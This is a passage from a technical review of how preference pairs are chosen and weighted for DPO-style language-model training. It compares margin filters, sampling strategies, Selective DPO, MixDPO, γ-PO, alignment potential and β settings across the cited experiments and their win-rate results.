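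In the second step, they randomly remove some of the remaining pairs, more often those with a small absolute margin. (The paper presents its formula as the chance of keeping a pair, but the formula gives small margins the highest value, so it must be the chance of removal.) With their usual settings, the chance of removal is 88% at a margin of 13, 50% at 14 and 12% at 15. The margins are this large because they are plain differences in log-probability between the two responses, without β or a reference model. Long responses have low log-probabilities, so a negative starting margin may mean only that the chosen response is longer.

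Ru and colleagues trained four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with DPO on 8,000 HH-RLHF pairs, and measured how often a judge preferred the tuned model's answer to the original model's. Removing 6% of the pairs raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.8 points on average. The gain shrank to 0.9 points when they also arranged each training batch to contain a wide spread of margins. Arranging the batches this way without removing any pairs raised the win rate by about 3 points, so a better arrangement of the data may achieve much of what the filter does. Each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.8 points, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any one model.

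In a separate test on the smallest model, the win rate peaked when the filter removed 10% of the pairs and fell as it removed more. Ru and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of informative pairs. BeeS removes 90%, but it starts from a larger dataset, so the two results may not conflict. The best filter in *RMO* left about 7,200 pairs, and BeeS left 6,000.

The exact cut-off may matter less than either result suggests. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) varied the minimum rating gap in Direct Nash Optimization, a relative of DPO that also trains on a model's own answers. Raising the minimum from 1 to 5 cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, yet the length-controlled win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0% and was highest at a minimum of 3. At high cut-offs, more of the chosen responses also came from a stronger teacher model. No run included pairs with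 gaps below 1, so the experiment shows that clear pairs are highly redundant but doesn't test close ones.

### Building pairs from a model's own samples

Developers who generate their own responses can choose the margin when they build a pair, instead of filtering afterwards. They often pair the best sample with the worst. For example, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four answers per prompt, having a judge model score them from 1 to 10, and pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. The LLM-jp-4 developers also excluded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

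Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that a wider margin does not always improve results. Taking more samples per prompt widens the margin, since the best response gets better and the worst gets worse. With Llama 3 Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 45.2% with five samples per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

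To find out which pairs work best, they drew 200 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with the ArmoRM reward model. They computed the mean and standard deviation (SD) of each prompt's scores and picked seven answers: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two SDs above and below it. Seven answers make 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets and trained four models on each. The table shows the results when the highest-scoring answer was the chosen response.

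| Rejected response | Llama base | Llama Instruct | Mistral base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| 2 SDs below the mean | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| 1 SD below | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| Mean | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| 1 SD above | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| 2 SDs above | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |
| No DPO | 7.5% | 23.8% | 6.9% | 17.6% |

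Rejecting the answer two standard deviations below the mean was best for all four models, although for Llama Instruct any answer from there up to the mean worked about equally well. Pairs of neighbouring top answers did worst, improving each model by only one to three points over no training. Contradicted pairs made models worse in the experiments by Deng and colleagues, but this experiment had none because the reward model supplied all the labels.

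Some developers choose close pairs on purpose. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a reasoning model in two phases. The first compares the best strategy for a problem with the alternatives. The second mostly compares a solution with a refined version that uses the same strategy, and prioritizes pairs with margins below 0.15 so that the model learns small improvements in the steps. The solutions in these pairs differ by a deliberate refinement, whereas two random samples with similar scores may not.

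#### The same margin at different levels

All 21 pairings together show that a pair's usefulness does not depend on its margin alone. For Llama Instruct, three of the pairings had named positions two standard deviations apart.

| Chosen | Rejected | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 SDs below | 38.8% |
| 1 SD above | 1 SD below | 43.7% |
| 2 SDs above | Mean | 47.8% |

Moving both responses up by two SDs added nine points without changing the gap. A margin filter can't detect this difference.

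The mathematics of DPO helps to explain why the chosen response matters so much. If chosen responses come from a distribution π_w and rejected ones independently from π_l, the model that minimises the DPO loss makes the probability of each response proportional to

π_ref × (π_w / π_l)^(1/β).

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) considers the case in which β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model. Then π_l and π_ref cancel and the model reproduces π_w, the distribution of chosen responses, so it can't be expected to write much better answers than those. The paper also cites earlier results in which pairing the best sample with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst. In practice β is usually far below 1, which magnifies the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, so the rejected ones still have some influence.

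#### Why the very worst answer is a poor choice

Xiao and colleagues attribute the weak results of best-against-worst pairs to overfitting. These pairs had the lowest training loss of any that included the best answer, but not the highest win rate. The lowest-scoring of 200 answers is often an outlier, and a model can learn to avoid whatever is odd about it without learning much about ordinary answers.

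They also argue on theoretical grounds that the expected gap between the highest and lowest of n scores grows roughly as 2 × SD × √(2 log n), so the loss, −log σ of the gap, flattens out and the model stops learning from the pair. This confuses the scores with the implicit reward in the DPO loss. The implicit reward is zero for every response at the start of training, so even the pair with the widest score gap begins with a weight of 0.5. The loss flattens only after the model has learned to separate the two responses, which it may do quickly if one is an outlier.

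Their practical rule is to use the best of n samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. Results improved for all four models as n rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop for Llama Instruct after 100. They describe the worst of five as an approximation of the response two standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below, but for the Llama models, rejecting a response one standard deviation below the mean worked nearly as well as rejecting one two below.

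The improvement takes a lot of sampling. With 400 samples per prompt, pairing the best answer with the one two standard deviations below the mean gave Llama Instruct 49.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and 37.3% on Arena-Hard. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier DPO scores of 48.2% and 35.2% for the same model, using the usual pairing of the best and worst of five samples.

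## Wrong label, too hard, or the wrong training loss

Some preference pairs make a language model worse when it trains on them with DPO, and the right fix depends on the cause. If the labels are wrong, the pairs need correcting or removing. If the labels are right but the comparisons are too hard for the model, a larger model may still learn from them. If the DPO loss is the problem, a different loss might make the same pairs useful.

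Gao and colleagues used validation loss, computed with models that had not trained on the pair, to look for harmful pairs. They ran DPO on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in three ways: on all pairs in random order, on all pairs sorted from lowest to highest validation loss, and on only the low-loss pairs in random order. In the sorted runs, performance dropped when training reached the high-loss pairs. Shuffling the low-loss pairs made little difference, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the high-loss pairs. On UltraFeedback, the high-loss pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% across the four models.

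### Flipping the hardest labels

Gao and colleagues tested whether wrong labels caused the drop by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of pairs in Argilla 7k. They then trained Mistral 7B on the pairs in order of validation loss. The win rate still fell, so they concluded that label noise is not the primary cause.

The test could succeed only if most of those labels were wrong. If 30% of the hardest pairs were mislabelled, swapping all their labels would correct that 30% and make the other 70% wrong.

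Wrong labels are also unlikely to be spread evenly over the hardest 40%. Suppose that in a dataset of 1,000 pairs, 80 of the 100 pairs with the highest losses are mislabelled, as are 30 of the next 300.

| Treatment | Wrong labels among the hardest 400 pairs |
|---|---|
| Leave all labels alone | 110 |
| Swap all 400 | 290 |
| Swap only the hardest 100 | 50 |

In this example, swapping a smaller group would more than halve the errors, while the test Gao and colleagues ran would nearly triple them. When they inspected Argilla 7k, they found correct labels around the 60th percentile of loss and wrong labels on two of the three highest-loss pairs, which suggests a similar pattern.

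The choice of dataset also favours their conclusion. They ran the flip test only on Argilla 7k, which they describe as high-quality, and not on UltraFeedback, which they note contains mislabelled examples. The drop was larger on UltraFeedback, as one would expect if wrong labels caused part of it.

A more selective correction on UltraFeedback also did little. When the ArmoRM reward model was used to choose which labels to swap, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama 3 8B. This is better evidence against the wrong-label explanation, but its strength depends on how often ArmoRM is right. When Liu and colleagues used a single older reward model to choose swaps, people agreed with only 57% of them. If ArmoRM is no more accurate, its wrong swaps would offset most of the correct ones.

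Gao and colleagues tested two other explanations for the drop. The model might forget what it learned from easy pairs when the data suddenly change, so they mixed randomly chosen pairs into every batch. The learning rate might be wrong for the hard pairs, so they tried higher and lower rates. Neither change prevented the drop.

### Selective DPO

Gao and colleagues prefer the explanation that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. Their method, Selective DPO, treats pairs with higher validation loss as harder, drops the harder half, and runs DPO on the rest from easy to hard. Computing the losses first requires training six models, each on half the data, which takes as much compute as three passes over the full dataset.

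| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO on all pairs | 15.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | 27.1% | 28.9% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO on all pairs | 18.2% | 15.5% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO | 24.9% | 25.3% | 24.1% |

The gains are large, but the AlpacaEval 2 results are somewhat optimistic because Gao and colleagues chose the 50% cut-off using the same 805 prompts, with ArmoRM as the judge. They did not use Arena-Hard to choose the cut-off, and both models also improved by seven or eight points there.

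The tuned models also write longer answers, which Gao and colleagues list as a limitation. Raw win rates rose by 16.4 and 9.8 points, but length-controlled win rates rose by only 12.0 and 6.7. The Arena-Hard scores here are not corrected for length, so longer answers may also explain some of that gain.

Changing the loss can achieve much of the same improvement without removing any data. WPO, a DPO variant that weights pairs by how likely the current model is to write their responses, scored 24.4% for Mistral and 23.1% for Llama on the length-controlled measure. For both models, its gain over ordinary DPO was about three quarters of Selective DPO's gain.

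Removing the hard pairs also lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Mistral scored 40.7% before preference tuning, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the Selective DPO score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues point out that many of the excluded pairs involve mathematics, and that the tuned model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the test did not accept. The other three models scored one to six points lower with Selective DPO than with ordinary DPO.

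### Larger models can use more of the data

If model capacity is the limit, larger models should be able to learn from more of the hard pairs. Gao and colleagues tested this with three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on Argilla 7k, training each model ten times on pairs sorted from easy to hard. They fitted a parabola to the win rates and took its peak as the best share of the data to train on.

| Parameters | Best share of the data |
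|---|---|
| 3 billion | 64% |
| 7 billion | 71% |
| 14 billion | 81% |

This fits the capacity explanation, but wrong labels could produce the same pattern. Each model's own losses were used to sort its data, and larger models are probably better at detecting wrong labels. Suppose 15% of the labels are wrong and no pair is too hard. A larger model might place nearly all the wrong labels in the last 15% of its ordering, so performance would start to suffer only after about 85% of the data. A smaller model might scatter them over the last 35%, so performance would start to suffer after about 65%. The best share of the data to train on would then rise with model size even though wrong labels caused all the harm.

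One experiment that would help separate the two explanations is to sort the data by the 14-billion-parameter model's losses and train the 3-billion-parameter model in that order. If the small model still peaked at 64%, capacity would be the better explanation. Gao and colleagues tried the reverse, training a 7-billion-parameter model on an order from a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger model did slightly worse than with its own order, which would be expected under either explanation.

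### Difficult prompts in self-play

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) study the difficulty of prompts instead of pairs in *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, where "self-play" means that the model trains on its own answers. They had models write ten answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored the answers with a Skywork reward model, and treated a low average score as a sign of a difficult prompt. For the training pairs, they sampled five answers per prompt and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest.

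They then ran DPO separately on the hardest quarter of the prompts and on the same number of easier ones. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last column is the average of three random selections.

| Model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (SFT version) | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
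| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Training on hard prompts improved all three models, so the pairs were not harmful by themselves, but they helped the two weaker models less than easier pairs did. The gap between hard and easy prompts nearly disappeared for Tülu 3 8B, which builds on Llama 3.1 8B and has the same number of parameters. "Capacity" in this experiment must therefore mean what a model has already learned to do, rather than its size.

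Adding the hard prompts to the easier ones slightly lowered the win rates of Tülu and Mistral. Removing the hardest 30% raised Tülu's length-controlled win rate from 34.4% to 36.9%, while removing a random 30% lowered it to 33.5%. Tülu's win rate fell again when more than 30% was removed. Removing the hardest half raised Mistral's from 29.2% to 31.0%. The gains on Arena-Hard were about half a point, which could easily be chance. As with Selective DPO, the researchers suggest tuning the cut-off on a benchmark such as AlpacaEval 2.

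Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the hard prompts simply lacked good chosen responses. For the hardest 20% or 40% of prompts, they used the best of 20 samples instead of the best of five, but Tülu's win rate dropped by about a point. Taking the chosen responses from the much larger Llama 3 70B made no difference for the hardest 20% and lowered the win rate by eight points for the hardest 40%. They conclude that the trained model's capacity is the limit. However, Llama's responses also differ in style, and Tülu's answers became about a quarter longer in the 40% run with those responses, so Tülu may have learned Llama's style more than the quality of its answers.

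A low average score also may not mean that a prompt is difficult. Bradley–Terry training determines only the score differences between responses to the same prompt, so a reward model could score one type of prompt lower for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Xiao and colleagues found that a second reward model ranked the prompts similarly, which gives more reason to trust the measure, but both models could share a bias.

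### How DPO can make good answers less likely

DPO trains a model to widen the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and it can do this while lowering the probability of both. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". Other responses must then become more likely, and DPO does not directly control which ones.

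For example, a prompt has three possible one-word answers, and in the preference pair "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected. The model represents each word by two numbers: "No" is (−1, 0), "Never" is (−2, 1) and "Yes" is (1, 0). DPO moves the model's internal state in the direction of the chosen word minus the rejected one, which is (1, −1). Each word's score changes by the dot product of its two numbers with this direction, which equals its first number minus its second. The score therefore falls by 1 for "No" and by 3 for "Never", but rises by 1 for "Yes".

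| Answer | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 85% | 53% |
| Never (rejected) | 5% | 0.4% |
| Yes | 10% | 46% |

The log-probability gap between "No" and "Never" has grown by 2. With β at 0.1, the implicit margin is 0.2 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.60. Training appears to be working, but the model is now almost as likely to answer "Yes" as "No". "Never" is a stronger form of "No", so training the model away from "Never" also moves it towards "Yes".

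Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. When they trained OLMo 1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1% on average over ten runs, and "Yes" became more likely. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings, such as lowercase "yes".

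A more realistic test used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. The model had written both responses in each pair, and for more than 70% of the prompts both were refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

#### Similar responses and small margins

Displacement depends on how similar the two responses are inside the model. Razin and colleagues measure this with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

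CHES = ⟨H_c, H_r⟩ − ‖H_c‖²,

where H_c and H_r are the sums of the model's internal representations over the words of the chosen and rejected responses. They ran DPO on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. The higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

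In the refusal experiment, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

This is a reason to filter by similarity, which is different from filtering by margin. Two answers to a multiplication problem can differ by one digit, yet one is right and the other wrong. A one-line answer about wine stains and a full-page one can be equally good but share little text.

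Pang and colleagues nevertheless argue that displacement explains why small-margin pairs harm DPO, but their data offer little support for this. On UltraFeedback, pairs with smaller rating gaps tended to have less similar responses, as measured by a separate embedding model. They call this counterintuitive and suggest that the choice of embedding model may explain it. Their training curves for easy and difficult pairs show the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy and margins, all of which can improve while the chosen responses become less likely.

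Displacement also occurs in pairs that aren't close. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) predicts that, under mild conditions, standard DPO lowers the probability of every response in the training data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell on test data too. Since DPO often improves models, much of this displacement must be harmless. Mathematics may be an exception. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that only a few responses to a maths problem are correct, so lowering their probability is more likely to do damage.

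### MixDPO: imitation for close pairs

Pang and colleagues propose keeping the close pairs but training on them with a different loss. Their method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5, starting with the widest gaps. It then runs SFT on the remaining 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs, which trains the model to imitate the chosen response without using the rejected one.

MixDPO raised Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%, and its raw win rate from 16.8% to 36.7%. But its win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 20.4% to 16.6%, or from 31.2% to 26.3% if ties count as half a win. Mistral 7B gained 2.5 points on the length-controlled measure, and its Arena-Hard win rate did not fall.

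The gains also depended heavily on the cut-off.

| Pairs that go to SFT | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| 7,387 (gap below 0.5) | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| 18,653 (gap below 1) | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| 30,653 (gap below 1.5) | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Model before preference tuning | 3.7% | 10.2% |

Using half the pairs for SFT removed almost all the benefit of DPO. SFT comes last, so a long SFT stage can overwrite what the model learned before it. Pang and colleagues picked the best of three cut-offs on AlpacaEval 2, so the result at 0.5 is probably somewhat inflated.

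#### Selective DPO in the same tests

Pang and colleagues also tested Selective DPO, using the validation losses that Gao and colleagues released. On UltraFeedback, it raised Llama's raw win rate to 30.4% but left the length-controlled win rate at 8.9%, slightly below ordinary DPO's. For Mistral, the length-controlled rate fell from 5.1% to 3.9%. Pang and colleagues used a different judge, but they did not reproduce the large length-controlled gains that Gao and colleagues reported.

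Selective DPO did much worse on the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, scoring 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for ordinary DPO and 29.5% for MixDPO. A score that low suggests training damaged the model. Selective DPO uses the same low β as the runs in which Deng and colleagues saw garbled text, so the poor score may reflect the training settings more than the choice of pairs.

MixDPO also did better on mathematics. Mistral scored 38.5% on GSM8K before preference tuning and the same after MixDPO, but only 30.5% after ordinary DPO and 28.5% after Selective DPO. All the scores are multiples of half a point, so the test probably used only about 200 problems, and small differences in score mean little.

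#### Does SFT use the comparison?

In MixDPO, the label on a close pair only determines which response the model imitates. If the responses are equally good, the model could imitate either one, and the comparison would add nothing. Even when the chosen response is slightly better, the model can't learn why from the pair, because the SFT loss doesn't use the rejected response.

A wrong label on a close pair does less harm with SFT than with DPO, because the model only imitates a slightly worse response instead of learning to avoid the better one.

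Imitation could still have some value, because the chosen response seems to matter most in DPO too. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately and found that the quality of the chosen ones affected the result much more. But the chosen responses in UltraFeedback are not good enough to imitate on a large scale. When Pang and colleagues trained Llama on all of them using SFT, with no DPO, its length-controlled win rate fell from 3.7% to 0.3%.

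So the short SFT stage probably helps for some reason other than the quality of its responses. Pang and colleagues suggest that it counteracts DPO's tendency to produce overly long answers. It may also keep good responses from becoming too unlikely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes a DPO variant with an added SFT term. The implicit reward of the chosen responses stayed within 0.1 of zero, while that of the rejected ones fell to −14.2. SFT on almost any decent text, including the chosen responses of clear pairs, could have either effect.

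One of their tests does suggest that it matters which pairs go to SFT. They swapped the closest tenth of the pairs with the next-closest tenth, so that DPO trained on the closest pairs and SFT on slightly clearer ones. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%, erasing the gain over ordinary DPO. Either the closest pairs are bad for DPO or they are especially good for SFT.

Another of their experiments makes it look less likely that DPO on ties does serious harm. They ran DPO on sets of 2,000 pairs whose responses had identical ratings. The length-controlled win rate fell by about a point for Llama and rose by one to two points for Mistral. The results differed little between pairs of good responses and pairs of poor ones. A useful control would be to run MixDPO with the rejected responses of the close pairs in the SFT stage. If the win rate stayed the same, the labels on those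 pairs would be contributing nothing.

Pang and colleagues tested other remedies for displacement, and none helped. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss for every pair lowered Llama's length-controlled win rate to 4.3%, and two other modified losses scored about the same. Removing the 50% of pairs with the highest CHES scores gave a win rate of 6.2%, and removing the top 10% gave 8.1%. If displacement were the main reason close pairs do harm, at least some of these changes should have beaten ordinary DPO. But Razin and colleagues had to remove at least 85% of their pairs to prevent displacement, so the CHES filters may have removed too few.

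### Dynamic target margins

A milder option is to keep every pair in preference training but push less hard on the close ones. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, do this with a method called γ-PO. It adds a target γ to the loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(margin − γ).

A pair's weight in the update becomes σ(γ − margin), so a higher target γ gives the pair more weight and pushes the model harder to separate the two responses. SimPO, a DPO variant that uses the average log-probability per word and no reference model, has the same target for all pairs. γ-PO raises the target for pairs with a large implicit margin and lowers it for pairs with a small one. A penalty keeps the targets close to a common value.

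| Implicit margin | Weight with a fixed target of 1 | Adjusted target | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| −4 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

In this example, the close pair still has more weight than the clear one, but the difference is smaller. A lower target, like a soft label, makes the model less certain about a close pair. Sun and colleagues show that their method is approximately equivalent to smoothing labels more when the margin is small. A lower target offers almost no protection against a label that strongly conflicts with the model's prediction.

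Sun and colleagues tested γ-PO on four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 1.0 to 2.8 points when added to DPO and by 1.1 to 5.7 points when added to SimPO. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so most of the individual gains could be due to chance, but all eight were positive. Training took less than 1% longer.

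The changing targets may not have caused all of these gains. In the plots for Mistral, the targets range only from about 0.23 to 0.28, which changes a pair's weight by little more than 0.01. Yet Mistral's length-controlled win rate rose by 1.9 points with SimPO.

They also trained Mistral again with a random 10% or 20% of the labels flipped. At both noise levels, γ-PO raised SimPO's average score on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard by about 1.5 points, while SimPO with the same label smoothing for every pair gained 1.0 point. Adapting the target to each pair therefore added at most about half a point.

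## Why the experiments give opposite answers

Lin et al. and Deng et al. trained better models on wide-margin pairs, while Qi et al. recommend the pairs with the smallest margins. Label noise could explain the disagreement, since removing close pairs should help more when those pairs are often mislabeled. Wibisono, Ismail et al. tested difficulty separately from noise in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* by assuming an oracle reward model, which gives every response its true score.

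One study compared easy and hard preference pairs, measuring difficulty by the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses. It tested them on reward models, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from their relative scores. Easier pairs consistently gave better results, particularly with smaller base models, even when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the post-training compute.

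If training on easy pairs works better even when the labels are right, wrong labels can't be the only reason to filter. Correct labels may still make a model overestimate how much better one response is. When two responses are close in quality, some annotators would normally prefer the worse one, and unanimous labels omit those votes, which would keep the margin small. This matters less for very clear pairs because hardly anyone would prefer the worse response.

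Reward variance is another possible explanation in reinforcement learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training can be extremely slow when a model's answers all get similar rewards, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. For two equally likely answers, a reward gap of 3 gives a variance of 2.25, and a gap of 0.2 gives only 0.01. The effect is probably weaker in GRPO, which usually divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group.

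Reward variance may also reconcile this result with Pikus and colleagues' finding that GRPO gained most from the maths problems that a model failed most often. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the reward variance is 0.05 for a problem that the model solves 95% of the time and 0.21 for one that it solves 30% of the time. A hard maths problem can therefore have a high reward variance, whereas a close preference pair has a low one.

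### How much the model has left to learn

A wide margin is of little use if the model has already learned the preference. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, start from the mathematics of DPO, in which a perfectly trained model's implicit margin equals the true reward margin. They use a reward model's margin as the target and subtract the margin that the language model has now:

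alignment potential = |r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)| − |r̂(x, y_c) − r̂(x, y_r)|.

In the invented example below, each rule keeps two of four pairs.

| Pair | External margin | Implicit margin | Potential | Widest external | Smallest implicit | Highest potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, not yet learned | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | keep | keep | keep |
| Clear, already learned | 4.8 | 4.5 | 0.3 | keep | drop | drop |
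| Moderate, partly learned | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | drop | drop | keep |
| Near tie | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | drop | keep | drop |

Choosing the widest external margins selects a pair that the model has already learned, while choosing the smallest implicit margins selects a near tie. Both rules select these instead of the moderate pair, which the model can still learn from.

The absolute values guard against mistakes by the reward model. In one real pair, the reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 above the right one, while the language model favoured the right answer by 5.5. A signed difference would be 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so a filter would keep this mislabelled pair among the first. With absolute values, the potential is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to judge the top 10% of pairs under each version,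 and it agreed with the labels notably more often with absolute values.

But the score would also be 0.7 if the reward model had been right and the language model wrong. The filter would then probably discard a pair from which the model could have learned a lot.

#### Results with alignment potential

Huang and colleagues kept the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000, and trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on them with SimPO. The models wrote the responses themselves, and ArmoRM supplied the labels. Compared with a random 40%, the selected pairs raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other, and raised Arena-Hard results by 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting pairs with wide external margins or small implicit margins also helped, but less. So advice to keep large-margin pairs and advice to keep small-margin pairs can both be reasonable for the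 same dataset when they refer to different margins.

A further experiment began with 10,000 pairs and added 10,000 more, chosen in three ways. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and loss | Unselected pairs | Widest external margins | Highest potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 42.7% | 40.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, SimPO | 35.8% | 41.1% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, DPO | 62.6% | 63.3% | 63.9% |
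| Gemma 2 9B, SimPO | 66.4% | 66.8% | 66.9% |

Alignment potential came first in every row, but its lead over unselected pairs was large in only one. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the unselected pairs used ordinary UltraFeedback prompts, while the selected pairs used prompts that the language model had rewritten.

The method also has an advantage over its rivals because developers can tune it. DPO's implicit reward is zero for every response before training, so Huang and colleagues use SimPO's version, which is β times the average log-probability per word. This measures which response the model would more naturally write, so it's only a rough guide to what the model has learned about preferences. β sets how much this term counts. With β near zero, the method ranks pairs by external margin alone, and with a very large β it ranks them by implicit margin,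 smallest first. Tuning β can therefore give results close to either rival's, or better than both. Huang and colleagues list the need to tune β as a limitation.

They also prove that choosing the pairs with the largest remaining error takes less than half as many training steps as choosing pairs at random. The proof uses the true rewards and the exact share of raters who prefer each response. It also uses the absolute difference between the target and current margins, so it doesn't directly cover the formula in their experiments.

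Alignment potential explains less of the conflict between the results of Deng and colleagues and those of Qi and colleagues. Deng and colleagues kept pairs with large implicit margins and Qi and colleagues kept pairs with small ones, but both computed the margins with models other than the ones they then trained. A margin from another model measures how clearly that model separates the two responses, and only indirectly how much the model being trained has left to learn from the pair.

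### The strength of the DPO penalty

The setting β also determines how far DPO training itself has to separate two responses before a pair loses its influence. A pair's weight falls to 0.05 at an implicit margin of 3. To reach that margin, the gap between the two log-probabilities has to grow by 6 when β is 0.5, by 30 when β is 0.1, and by 300 when β is 0.01.

*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) studied how β interacts with the data, using two datasets built from HH-RLHF. The "low gap" set was the original data. The "high gap" set kept the chosen responses but replaced the rejected ones with answers from a small model, Pythia 2.8B, after SFT. When Pythia 1.4B was trained on the low-gap pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42% to 33%. On the high-gap pairs, a higher β tended to improve the win rate. A study that uses one β for both kinds of pair can therefore put one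 of them at a disadvantage.

The high-gap pairs differ from the low-gap ones in more than their margins. Their rejected answers all came from the same model, so training could lower the loss by learning to avoid that model's style. This may be why ordinary DPO's win rate fell from 50.2% to 29.2% when Wu and colleagues raised the share of high-gap pairs in the mix from 10% to 40%. The drop is therefore only weak evidence against wide margins in general.

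Wu and colleagues propose changing β for every training batch:

β = β₀ × [1 + α(M − M₀)],

where M is the batch's average implicit margin, M₀ is a running average over earlier batches, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. If β₀ is 0.1 and α is 0.5, a batch with an average margin 1 above the usual level gets a β of 0.15, and one that is 1 below gets 0.05. They combine this with a filter that keeps 80% of each batch and favours pairs with margins near the average, so it tends to remove both extremes.

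| Method | Pythia 410M | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2% | 51.5% |
| DPO with changing β | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| DPO with the filter | 29.0% | 53.4% |
| Both | 30.2% | 57.1% |

Filtering helped the smaller model more, and adjusting β helped the larger one more. For Pythia 2.8B, adjusting β without removing any pairs gained almost twice as much as filtering did.

The word "gap" can be misleading. The same paper describes low-gap pairs as informative, but one of its best filters drops the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients, which it describes as having the smallest gaps and being prone to flipped labels. This filter probably removes mainly contradicted pairs, because they get the most weight in the DPO update. Keeping near ties is compatible with dropping contradicted pairs, even though both are described as having a "small" margin.

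The best β seems to depend on subset size and training length as well as on the margins. In later experiments at a low β, Deng and colleagues got both good results and garbled text from small wide-margin subsets, which doesn't support a simple rule that wide-margin pairs need a high β.

### The model being trained

A pair can also help one model more than another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimate a pair's value from its influence, which they compute as

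influence ≈ (average gradient on a validation set) · (gradient on the pair).

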